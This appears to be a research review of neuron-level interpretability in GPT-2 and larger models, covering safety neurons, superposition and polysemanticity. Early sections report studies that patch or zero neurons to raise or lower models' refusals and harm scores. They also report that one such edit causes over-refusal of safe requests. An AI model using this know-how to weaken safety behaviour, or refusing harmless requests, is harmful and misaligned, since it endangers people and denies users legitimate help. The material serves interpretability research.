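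Vocabulary projection reveals little about what the safety neurons do. In Llama 2, the value vectors of some of the highest-ranked ones promote words related to food, conjunctions or closing brackets, rather than the swear words and insults that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium. Someone reading only the output weights would not have picked out these neurons. They may account for so much more of DPO's effect than the toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues patched because a change score selects the neurons that training altered most, whereas Yang's team chose neurons by what they promote.

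The researchers also trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted with 79.4% accuracy (76.2% in the revised paper) whether the response would be harmful. The classifier was more accurate with safety neurons than with random neurons from the same layers, but the gap narrowed as it used more neurons, so information about harm is probably spread widely through the model.

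### Neurons shared with helpfulness

Training a model to be safer often makes it less helpful, and vice versa. Researchers call this trade-off the *alignment tax*. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* explains it by an overlap between the neurons that change most in safety training and those that change most in helpfulness training. The two rankings of neurons by change score were very similar, with a correlation above 0.95 according to Papernotes. The rankings for reasoning were much less similar, so these neurons do not simply change in any kind of training.

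About 15,000 neurons ranked among the top for both safety and helpfulness. Copying their activations from the helpful version of Llama 2 into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points, but also raised its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 points and helpfulness by 3.5. For comparison, the official chat version of Llama 2 scores about −14 for harm on the same scale. Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons.

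This is plausible, but patching tends to make a model behave more like the one that supplied the activations, whichever neurons account for the difference between them. Patching the unshared neurons would show whether the shared ones are special. A simpler source of conflict is that a response can't both refuse a request and fulfil it, so some trade-off would remain even if safety and helpfulness used completely separate neurons.

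In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested the idea at GPT-2's scale on 54 reward models, which they trained from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, another family of small models. A *reward model* scores responses instead of writing them, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Tanwar and Atanasova trained some of the models to give higher scores to helpful responses, some to harmless ones, and some to both. The neurons in these models can affect whether a refusal gets a high score, but they don't produce refusals.

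For each goal, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. Nearly half were the same for both goals. This is well above the 10% expected by chance, but a neuron active on nearly all text would be selected for any goal. Because the reward models in each comparison came from the same pretrained model, they probably shared many such neurons.

Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero lowered the harmless model's accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret such results as evidence that neurons for one goal often suppress the other. However, general damage from ablation could explain much of the pattern. On an easy set of chat comparisons, the harmless model started at 18%, far below the 50% expected by chance, because it had learned to prefer the wrong responses. Ablation raised this to 35%.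 In the helpful model, accuracy on the same comparisons fell from 87% to 69%. On the helpfulness tasks with two candidate responses, nearly every score in both models moved towards 50%, as it would if ablation made their choices more random.

Their patching experiment is harder to explain this way. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful and harmless models into the mixed model pushed it in opposite directions. This result supports the idea of competition over shared neurons in GPT-2-scale models, but the experiment has the same weakness as the patching between the larger models.

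### An audit of neuron selectors

These studies use different rules to select neurons. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested such rules directly in *Faithfulness to Refusal* by setting weights to zero and measuring what changed. They treated each row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer as a unit, and zeroing a row sets one of the matrix's outputs to zero.

They first tested the rules on ordinary text, using five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A good rule should give low ranks to rows that the model can do without. The simpler rules ranked rows by the size of their weights, by average activation, or by weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (a method called Wanda). The others used integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or a combination of the two rankings. These are the results for Llama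 with 8 billion parameters:

| Selection rule | Similarity of rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |

This model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows that average activation or Wanda ranked as least important raised the model's perplexity above that level. These two rules also gave the most consistent rankings across samples of text, so consistency is poor evidence that a ranking identifies the rows that matter. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, more than 95% of the safety neurons were the same across five training runs with different random seeds, but the patching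 results are much better evidence that those neurons matter.

Eswar and colleagues also calculated the gap between the damage from zeroing the highest-ranked rows and the damage from zeroing the lowest-ranked rows. LRP had the largest gap because zeroing its top 30% raised perplexity to 8.3 million, compared with 1.4 million for integrated gradients. This difference means little because a model is already useless at a perplexity of 1.4 million.

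For refusal, they used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and four instruction-tuned models. They measured how strongly each model favoured opening words such as "Unfortunately" over words such as "Sure", and used the gradient methods to find rows that pushed towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. They gave lower scores to rows that mattered for ordinary text, then set the top-scoring rows to zero. The edit therefore makes a model refuse more by removing rows that favour compliance. These rows do not necessarily detect harm or promote refusals.

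In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised refusals of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate prompts. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts after the edit, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table compares this with the LRP edit:

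| Topic of harmful prompts | Rows zeroed | Refusals with selected rows | Refusals with random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The control shows that the particular rows matter, not just how many come from each layer. For hate, comparing the edit with the control overstates its effect, because zeroing random rows lowered refusals. The gain is 54 points over the control but about 32 over the unedited model.

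The edit was also less precise than it appeared on the harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 points even for the hate and crime edits. The medical and legal edits reduced it to about zero, so those models refused more but could do little else. The edit avoids broad over-refusal only if the safe prompts are fairly easy to recognize as safe.

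Ranking rows by average activation failed here too, lowering refusals of hate prompts from 49% to 12%. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the gradient methods compared harmful and harmless prompts, while the activation rule used only the size of each activation. The difference in mean activation between the two kinds of prompt would have been a closer match, so the result doesn't show that activations are useless for finding neurons related to refusal.

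LRP and integrated gradients both found rows that could be used to make the models refuse, but of all the rows in the top 1% of either ranking, only 3% to 6% were in both. Which method worked better depended on the model. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient for refusal, and they don't claim that any set is necessary. They connect this to evidence that refusal uses several independent directions in the residual stream. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also rejects the view that a single direction fully explains refusal.

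They also describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP layers, because 78% of the rows LRP ranked highest in the Llama model are in the matrices that compute neuron activations. But those matrices contain about two thirds of all the rows they ranked, so the concentration is mild.

### What carries over to GPT-2

The methods transfer easily to GPT-2. A researcher could fine-tune it to refuse, calculate change scores and patch activations token by token, with a random control for each layer. The row edit is simpler in GPT-2 because zeroing a neuron's key vector and bias makes the GELU's input 0, and since GELU(0) = 0, this is the same as zero ablation.

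In the larger models, the connection between rows and neurons is less direct because their MLP layers are *gated*. Each neuron has two input vectors, gᵢ and kᵢ:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Zeroing either input vector removes the neuron, so a ranking of rows lists each neuron twice. A gated neuron's second factor can also be large and negative, so the neuron can push strongly in the direction opposite to its value vector, whereas a GPT-2 neuron's activation never goes below about −0.17. This difference is probably one reason negative average activations are so much more common in GPT-2 medium than in the larger models that Yang and colleagues studied. A finding about how training changes positive and negative activations in one design may not hold in the other.

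There is no reason to expect particular neurons in these larger models to have counterparts in GPT-2, since few neurons match closely even between the copies of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues compared. Percentages don't carry over well either, because the 5% figure for safety neurons depends partly on where the researchers cut off their ranking and partly on a training method that could change only MLP neurons.

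Better methods also can't fix GPT-2's weakness at following instructions. A version trained to refuse might learn to react to words such as "bomb" without distinguishing a request for instructions from a question about history. Pairs of prompts like those that inspired Jain and colleagues' artificial language could test for this. But when GPT-2 doesn't refuse, it will often ramble instead of answering, which makes it hard to tell whether an ablation has removed refusal or just the ability to write a coherent reply. Measuring over-refusal is also difficult because it requires a model that could have given a useful answer.

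## Measurements of how many meanings GPT-2 neurons have

The experiments so far start from a concept, such as toxicity or refusal, and look for neurons associated with it. They rarely show what else those neurons respond to. A developer who switches off a neuron that fires on both insults and cricket scores will also affect the model's cricket reports, so it would be useful to know how many of GPT-2's neurons respond to one feature and how many to several unrelated ones.

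Nobody has a complete list of the features GPT-2 represents, so researchers can't count a neuron's meanings directly and have relied on indirect measures. The largest effort tested how well a short English description predicts when a neuron fires.

### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons and then grade it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

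1. The *explainer*, GPT-4, reads some of the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, along with its activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. The *simulator*, another copy of GPT-4, reads only the explanation and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

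The score depends on which texts the simulator gets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. Five random 64-token excerpts would include either only 3% of the time, so the simulator would usually have no activations to predict. Because of this problem, OpenAI also calculated scores on a mix of five random excerpts and five on which the neuron fires most strongly.

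A correlation doesn't show whether the simulator's errors would matter to GPT-2. OpenAI had a second score for this, based on replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much GPT-2's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

An explanation that scores 0 is no better than mean ablation. This score takes much more computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

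Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts about 1,700, which puts the share between 0.3% and 0.6% of all neurons. OpenAI's paper also reports 5,203 neurons (1.7%) whose explanations account for about half of the variance in their activations. Because the share of variance is the square of the correlation, this corresponds to a score of about 0.7, not 0.5.

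### Why a neuron might score badly

One possible reason for a low score is that the neuron has several meanings and the explanation covers only one. We can work out how much this would lower the score in a simple case. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and is rarely on, and the simulator correctly predicts every firing for one meaning but none of the others. On random text,

score ≈ √(share of firings that the named meaning accounts for)

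A neuron with two equally common meanings would then score 0.71. For a very good score of 0.8, the named meaning would have to account for 64% of firings, which leaves 36% for other meanings. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a share of about 2%, as if the neuron had 44 equally common meanings and the explanation covered one of them.

Multiple meanings are probably not the whole reason for such a low average, although some neurons may have dozens. The score should be raised both because an explanation can cover more than one meaning and because the mixed excerpts contain a neuron's strongest trigger more often than random text does.

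The low scores are partly due to GPT-4's limitations. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that GPT-4's explanations improved when it generated counterexamples and used them to revise its explanations. The simulator was also worse than people at predicting activations. Scores rose with the explainer's ability, so a current model would presumably do better than GPT-4 on the same neurons.

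A neuron may also have a single meaning that is hard to put into words. It might respond to a property that people have no name for, or matter mainly for its effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences. An explanation based only on the input would be the same in both cases.

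A further experiment suggests that GPT-4's limitations are not the only reason for the neurons' low scores. OpenAI started from random directions in the activations of layer 10 and adjusted them to raise their explanation scores. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so the same explainer and simulator can do well on some directions in that layer. The comparison favors the directions because the procedure optimized them for the score, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

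### Tests of the most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that should have been the most reliable, using a random sample of 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They tested each explanation in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. Second, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation.

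The neuron fired on 64% of the examples that fitted its explanation (precision), and 50% of the examples on which it fired fitted the explanation (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". Another, for colours, fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

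These error rates are high for the best 0.6% of explanations, but the test was strict. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong response to the right one. OpenAI had only suggested that these explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. The recall figure also depends on how many unrelated firings the test set included.

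Still, a wrong explanation could get a high score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the explanation gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, also describes this bias towards broad explanations.

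Many of the explanations are also vague enough to cover several meanings. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to". A similar phrase, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could refer to pizza toppings, Italian food or takeaways in general, and it gives the simulator no indication of which.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected behaviour. They used tasks whose answers depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. In GPT-2 XL, they copied neuron activations from one version of a prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the prompt the activations came from. For example, copying activations from a prompt that asks for the year after 2000 into one that asks for the year after 2023 should change the answer to 2001.

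Neurons in each layer were chosen by the score of the relevant explanation, by how selectively they fired on the relevant words, or at random. Choosing by explanation score worked about as well as choosing at random for every concept except numbers. Choosing by activation worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the effect of the whole layer. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, and much of it was lost when GPT-4 turned them into explanations.

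This second experiment is weak evidence about how many meanings a neuron has, because a neuron with one clear meaning can be redundant. Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 large had a much clearer effect, but the researchers who found it started from a behaviour and searched for the neuron responsible, which is a better way to find a neuron with a clear effect.

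High scores may not depend on what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features learned by sparse autoencoders can score about as well in a transformer with random weights as in a trained one. This result concerns features rather than neurons, but a similar comparison for GPT-2's neurons would show how much of their scores comes from patterns in the text alone.

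### Several explanations for one neuron

Because a neuron may have several meanings, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) allows several explanations per neuron in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them by meaning into five groups, and has a language model describe each group. OpenAI had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

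However, the method always produces five groups, even for a neuron with one meaning. Its developers deal with this by measuring how similar the five descriptions are, and they count a neuron as more polysemantic if the descriptions differ more. This works only if all five descriptions are accurate. To check them, the researchers generated texts that fitted each description and measured how often these activated the neuron more than ordinary text did, where 0.5 is chance:

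| Descriptions | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best description is usually quite good, even accounting for the 0.65 that the best of five wrong descriptions reaches by luck. But the average description is only modestly better than chance. A neuron with one good description and four poor ones would look highly polysemantic, because poor descriptions are likely to differ from each other.

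*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of explanations per neuron vary. One language model writes a broad explanation of a neuron's strongest activations, and another splits it into separate conditions. The method groups similar conditions and revises one explanation per group up to five times. It uses simulated activations to check whether each revision predicts the neuron's activations better. The revisions raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

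The following measurements come from models other than GPT-2. Neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 explanations, depending on the layer, while those in smaller Gemma and Qwen models had 2.2 to 2.5. These averages cover only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which might well have more meanings than the rest.

The explanations for a neuron also overlap. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as firing on the names of American university towns. NeuronScope gave it three explanations: the town name "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. These are three guesses about how broad a single meaning is. Another neuron received six explanations, nearly all about symbols, comments or mistakes in computer code. The number of explanations is therefore a poor estimate of the number of meanings.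 The experiments compared NeuronScope only with a version of itself without revision, so the score gains don't show that several explanations predict a neuron better than one.

Even if a neuron has several meanings, the strength of its activation may help to separate them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found GPT-2 neurons that were among the 5% most relevant for every category in a dataset. For some, such as neuron 480, each category tended to produce a somewhat different range of activations. A description that covers only when the neuron fires would leave out these differences.

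### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Another approach compares neurons across models instead of relying on descriptions of them. If a neuron fires on an arbitrary mixture of features, a model trained from different starting weights will probably not contain a neuron with the same mixture. A neuron that does recur is more likely to represent something simple. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 for this reason and called the neurons that recurred *universal*.

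They first found each neuron's closest match in each of the other four copies, using the correlation between activations. A high correlation is not enough, because many neurons respond to something as broad as computer code, and almost any mixture of them would match fairly well. So they also mixed the neurons of each layer in random proportions and found the closest match among these mixtures:

excess correlation = average over the other four copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

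Neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5, only a few percent of the total, counted as universal.

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers automatically labelled tokens with several hundred properties, such as being a plural noun or containing a digit. They then calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label explained. The most common family was neurons that fire on one word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron fired most on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to the previous token, the position in the text, or grammatical features such as negation. Neurons that responded to topics, including separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, were harder to label automatically.

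Before the nonlinearity, the universal neurons' values were also unusual. They were negative most of the time and occasionally very positive, as expected if each neuron responds to one rare feature. The other neurons' values usually had a distribution close to a bell curve, which is what adding many small, unrelated influences produces. If those influences are different features, then well over 90% of GPT-2's neurons respond to mixtures of features. But a neuron that tracked a single gradual property, such as how formal a text is, could also produce a bell curve.

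Universal neurons can have several meanings too. Gurnee and colleagues found many apparent duplicates within a single model, including 105 neurons that fire at the beginning of a text, but very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights. One possible explanation is that they respond to the same common feature, but each also responds to different, rarer features. These rarer features would barely affect a correlation measured over ordinary text.

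Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked at when such neurons appear during training. They compared five copies of GPT-2 small at three points, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at different thresholds for excess correlation:

| Threshold | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
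|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most universal neurons already existed at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when they emerged. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The choice of threshold matters much more than the amount of training. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the final figure almost fivefold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

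Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons to zero, which greatly changed the model's predictions, especially for neurons in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this can't be right, because it would mean that GPT-2 small works almost normally without 94% of its neurons. They may have zeroed a much smaller sample. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than other neurons, so a fair control would match the two groups on weight size, number and layer. The experiment probably shows that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because their meanings are clear.

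### One word with two meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in stories about lenders and in stories about rivers seems to have two unrelated meanings. But it may simply respond to the word "bank", which would make it monosemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this affects measurements of polysemantic neurons. (Polysemy is the linguist's term for one word having several meanings.)

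They used sentences in which people had tagged words with their dictionary meanings, and chose 407 nouns and verbs that each had two very different meanings. They then compared the MLP activations at the chosen words in pairs of sentences. The pairs formed a 2 × 2 design, illustrated here with simple examples:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
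| **Different word** | "car" and "automobile" | "car" and "river" |

Ait Hou and Hwa tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, a word used in two different senses, such as "bank" for a river and for money, activated more similar sets of neurons than two words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "automobile". The reverse should be true if neurons respond mainly to meaning. Pairs with the same word and the same meaning overlapped most, and unrelated words overlapped least.

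They summarized the size of the difference as

R = (overlap for same word only − overlap for same meaning only) / (overlap for both − overlap for neither)

In GPT-2 small, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If a shared word adds an amount W to the overlap and a shared meaning adds M, then R = (W − M)/(W + M). In the first layer, a shared word therefore adds about 6.5 times as much overlap as a shared meaning, and in the last layer it adds 1.8 times as much. These ratios assume that the two contributions add up, and the researchers' check suggests that they very nearly do.

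Part of this is expected, because GPT-2 starts with the same vector for "bank" whatever it means, and R for these starting vectors is already 0.71. R is only slightly higher in the first MLP layer and lower in all the later ones, so most of the effect in GPT-2 small could be left over from the input. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so in a sentence that begins "The bank of the river", it processes "bank" before the words that show which meaning is intended. The synonyms may also differ slightly in meaning, which would make the effect of meaning look smaller than it is.

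Ait Hou and Hwa then applied standard measures of polysemanticity to the same data. Among the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word but not a concept. This figure applies only to inputs deliberately selected because they contain words with several meanings, and it isn't the share of polysemantic neurons that are really monosemantic. Correcting the measure for neurons that detect particular words removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across layers. They consider this a lower bound, because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

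For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for *sense-selective* neurons, whose average activations for the word's two meanings differed by a Cohen's d of more than 2. Fewer than 1% of neurons in each layer of GPT-2 small qualified. With ten sentences per meaning, which is typical of their data, only about 0.03% of neurons would qualify by chance, so most of these differences are probably real. With only five sentences per meaning, about 1.3% could qualify by chance.

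To test whether GPT-2 small uses these neurons, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages. They repeated this for 53 words and measured the change in perplexity on sentences with each meaning:

| Neurons ablated | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Active for both meanings alike | −0.07 | +0.17 |
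| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for one meaning harmed predictions mainly for that meaning. The effect on the second meaning is fairly convincing, but the 0.55 rise in perplexity for the first is not, because removing random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which GPT-2 small favoured words that fitted the intended meaning 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that respond to both meanings alike lowered it by less than 1.

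A neuron that responds equally to both senses of "bank" is therefore poor evidence that a model represents two concepts with one neuron. But word form can't explain every neuron that responds to several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues had already found one in Pythia that fires on six unrelated phrases.

### How common polysemantic neurons are

The available percentages measure different things, and none of them is the share of neurons with exactly one meaning:

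| What the researchers counted | Model | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation scores at least 0.8 | GPT-2 XL | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Explanation accounts for about half of the variance | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Neuron recurs in other copies | GPT-2 medium | 1.3% |
| Neuron recurs in other copies | GPT-2 small | 2.4% to 11.3%, depending on the threshold |

The true share of monosemantic neurons could be higher or lower than these figures. They can miss a neuron with one meaning, since it may have no short description and no counterpart in another copy of the model. They also include some neurons with several meanings. Huang and colleagues found that even the best-explained neurons often fire on something else, and a neuron can recur across copies because of its most common meaning while having others.

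There is much stronger evidence that most GPT-2 neurons have no known short description that reliably predicts when they fire. Most therefore probably have several meanings, especially given the bell-shaped distributions, but some of the failures to find a description could be due to weak explainers or concepts without names. There is no good estimate of how many meanings a typical neuron has. PRISM fixes the number of descriptions in advance, and NeuronScope often counts overlapping descriptions separately and hasn't been tried on GPT-2.

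A better estimate would sample neurons at random, cover the whole range of their activations, and weight each meaning by how much of the neuron's activation it accounts for. A neuron that does 95% of its firing on medical text and 5% on recipes is polysemantic, and so is one that divides its firing equally among 20 topics. But the first could still be useful for monitoring or editing a model, while the second would be almost useless by itself.

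## Theories of why one neuron carries unrelated features

Many GPT-2 neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings, which is slightly surprising because the nonlinearity should favour giving each feature its own neuron. The most popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share. Elhage and colleagues argued for this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. But neurons can also end up with several meanings for other reasons, some of which apply even when there are more than enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

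### A network with more features than dimensions

The toy network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The researchers invent the features, so they know exactly what the network ought to represent. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an *importance* Iᵢ, which stands for how much that feature would help a real model's predictions. Training minimizes the weighted loss

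L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other 15. When the features were active less often, it began to store less important ones in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. When they were very rarely active, all the features it stored shared dimensions, including the most important ones.

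The loss on inputs with a single active feature shows what the network is trading off. If feature i has the value 1 and the rest are 0, summing over i gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second sum measures *interference*, the false signal that an active feature produces for features whose directions overlap with its own. The ReLU makes interference much less harmful because it removes any false signal below zero. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

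*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both are on. If each is on 1% of the time, the ReLU readout accounts for 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. The linear probes that researchers use to look for concepts can therefore do badly on a feature that the model stores and reads almost perfectly.

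### Five features in two dimensions

In two dimensions, five features that are equally important and equally rare spread out into a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Suppose every direction has length 1 and there is no bias. If one feature is on with value 1, the dot products are as follows:

| | Active feature | Its two neighbours | The two opposite features |
|---|---|---|---|
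| Angle from the active feature | 0° | 72° | 144° |
| Dot product | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |

The network recovers the active feature correctly but also outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, for a total squared error of 2 × 0.31², or 0.19. Dropping the feature would give an error of 1.

The error is much larger when two features that aren't neighbours are on together. Each of them then comes out at 0.19 instead of 1, while the absent feature between them gives the strongest signal, at 0.62. The total error is 1.69.

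The arrangement is worthwhile when features are rare, because such collisions become rare faster than the features do. If each feature is on with probability p, the benefit of representing it is proportional to p, but the chance that two given features are on together is p². The table compares the pentagon's average loss with the average loss of a network that gives two features a dimension each and always outputs the average value for the other three. All the features are equally important and either on or off.

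| How often each feature is on | Pentagon | Two features stored, three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.75 |

A trained network can improve on this by using a negative bias. If it lengthens the directions so that ‖Wᵢ‖² is 1.45 and sets each bias to −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes out as exactly 1 and its neighbours as 0. But this also shrinks weak signals, so a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

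Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes much less interference between features in a space as large as GPT-2 small's residual stream. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. If feature directions were random, it would typically take about 73 other features, all active at full strength, to produce a combined interference of 0.31.

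### Six features on four neurons

The pentagon example has no neurons, because nothing in that network singles out particular axes in the two-dimensional space. To see how superposition would affect searches like those in this report, suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and represents each feature by activating a pair of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron helps represent three of them.

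Later layers can tell the features apart by adding the activations of the right pair and subtracting the other two. The signal for insults, for example, could be ReLU(A + B − C − D). It is 2 when A and B are on, and 0 for any other pair. The table shows each feature's own signal when that feature is present:

| Feature | Neurons on | Intact | A ablated | A and B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | A, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
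| Cricket | A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipes | A, D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| French | B, C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dates | B, D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Medicine | C, D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ablating neuron A weakens three features but removes none completely. A researcher looking for the insult neuron might see insults become only slightly less likely and conclude that A hardly matters. The ablation also damages the model's handling of cricket and recipes, which the researcher probably didn't test. To remove insults completely, the researcher has to ablate both A and B, which also weakens four of the other five features.

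Ablating A also makes insults harder to identify. Only B is then on, so the signals for French and dates rise from 0 to 1, equal to the signal for insults.

The effect of ablating one neuron in a pair depends on how later layers combine the two. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a readout with a threshold, in which two neurons that fire together activate a later neuron for cars but leave the later neurons for their other meanings below threshold. If the signal for insults were ReLU(A + B − 1), ablating A would abolish cricket and recipes as well as insults, so it would still be wrong to call A the insult neuron.

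This code also relies on the features being rare. Insults and medicine together activate all four neurons, as do cricket and dates, so later layers can't distinguish the two combinations.

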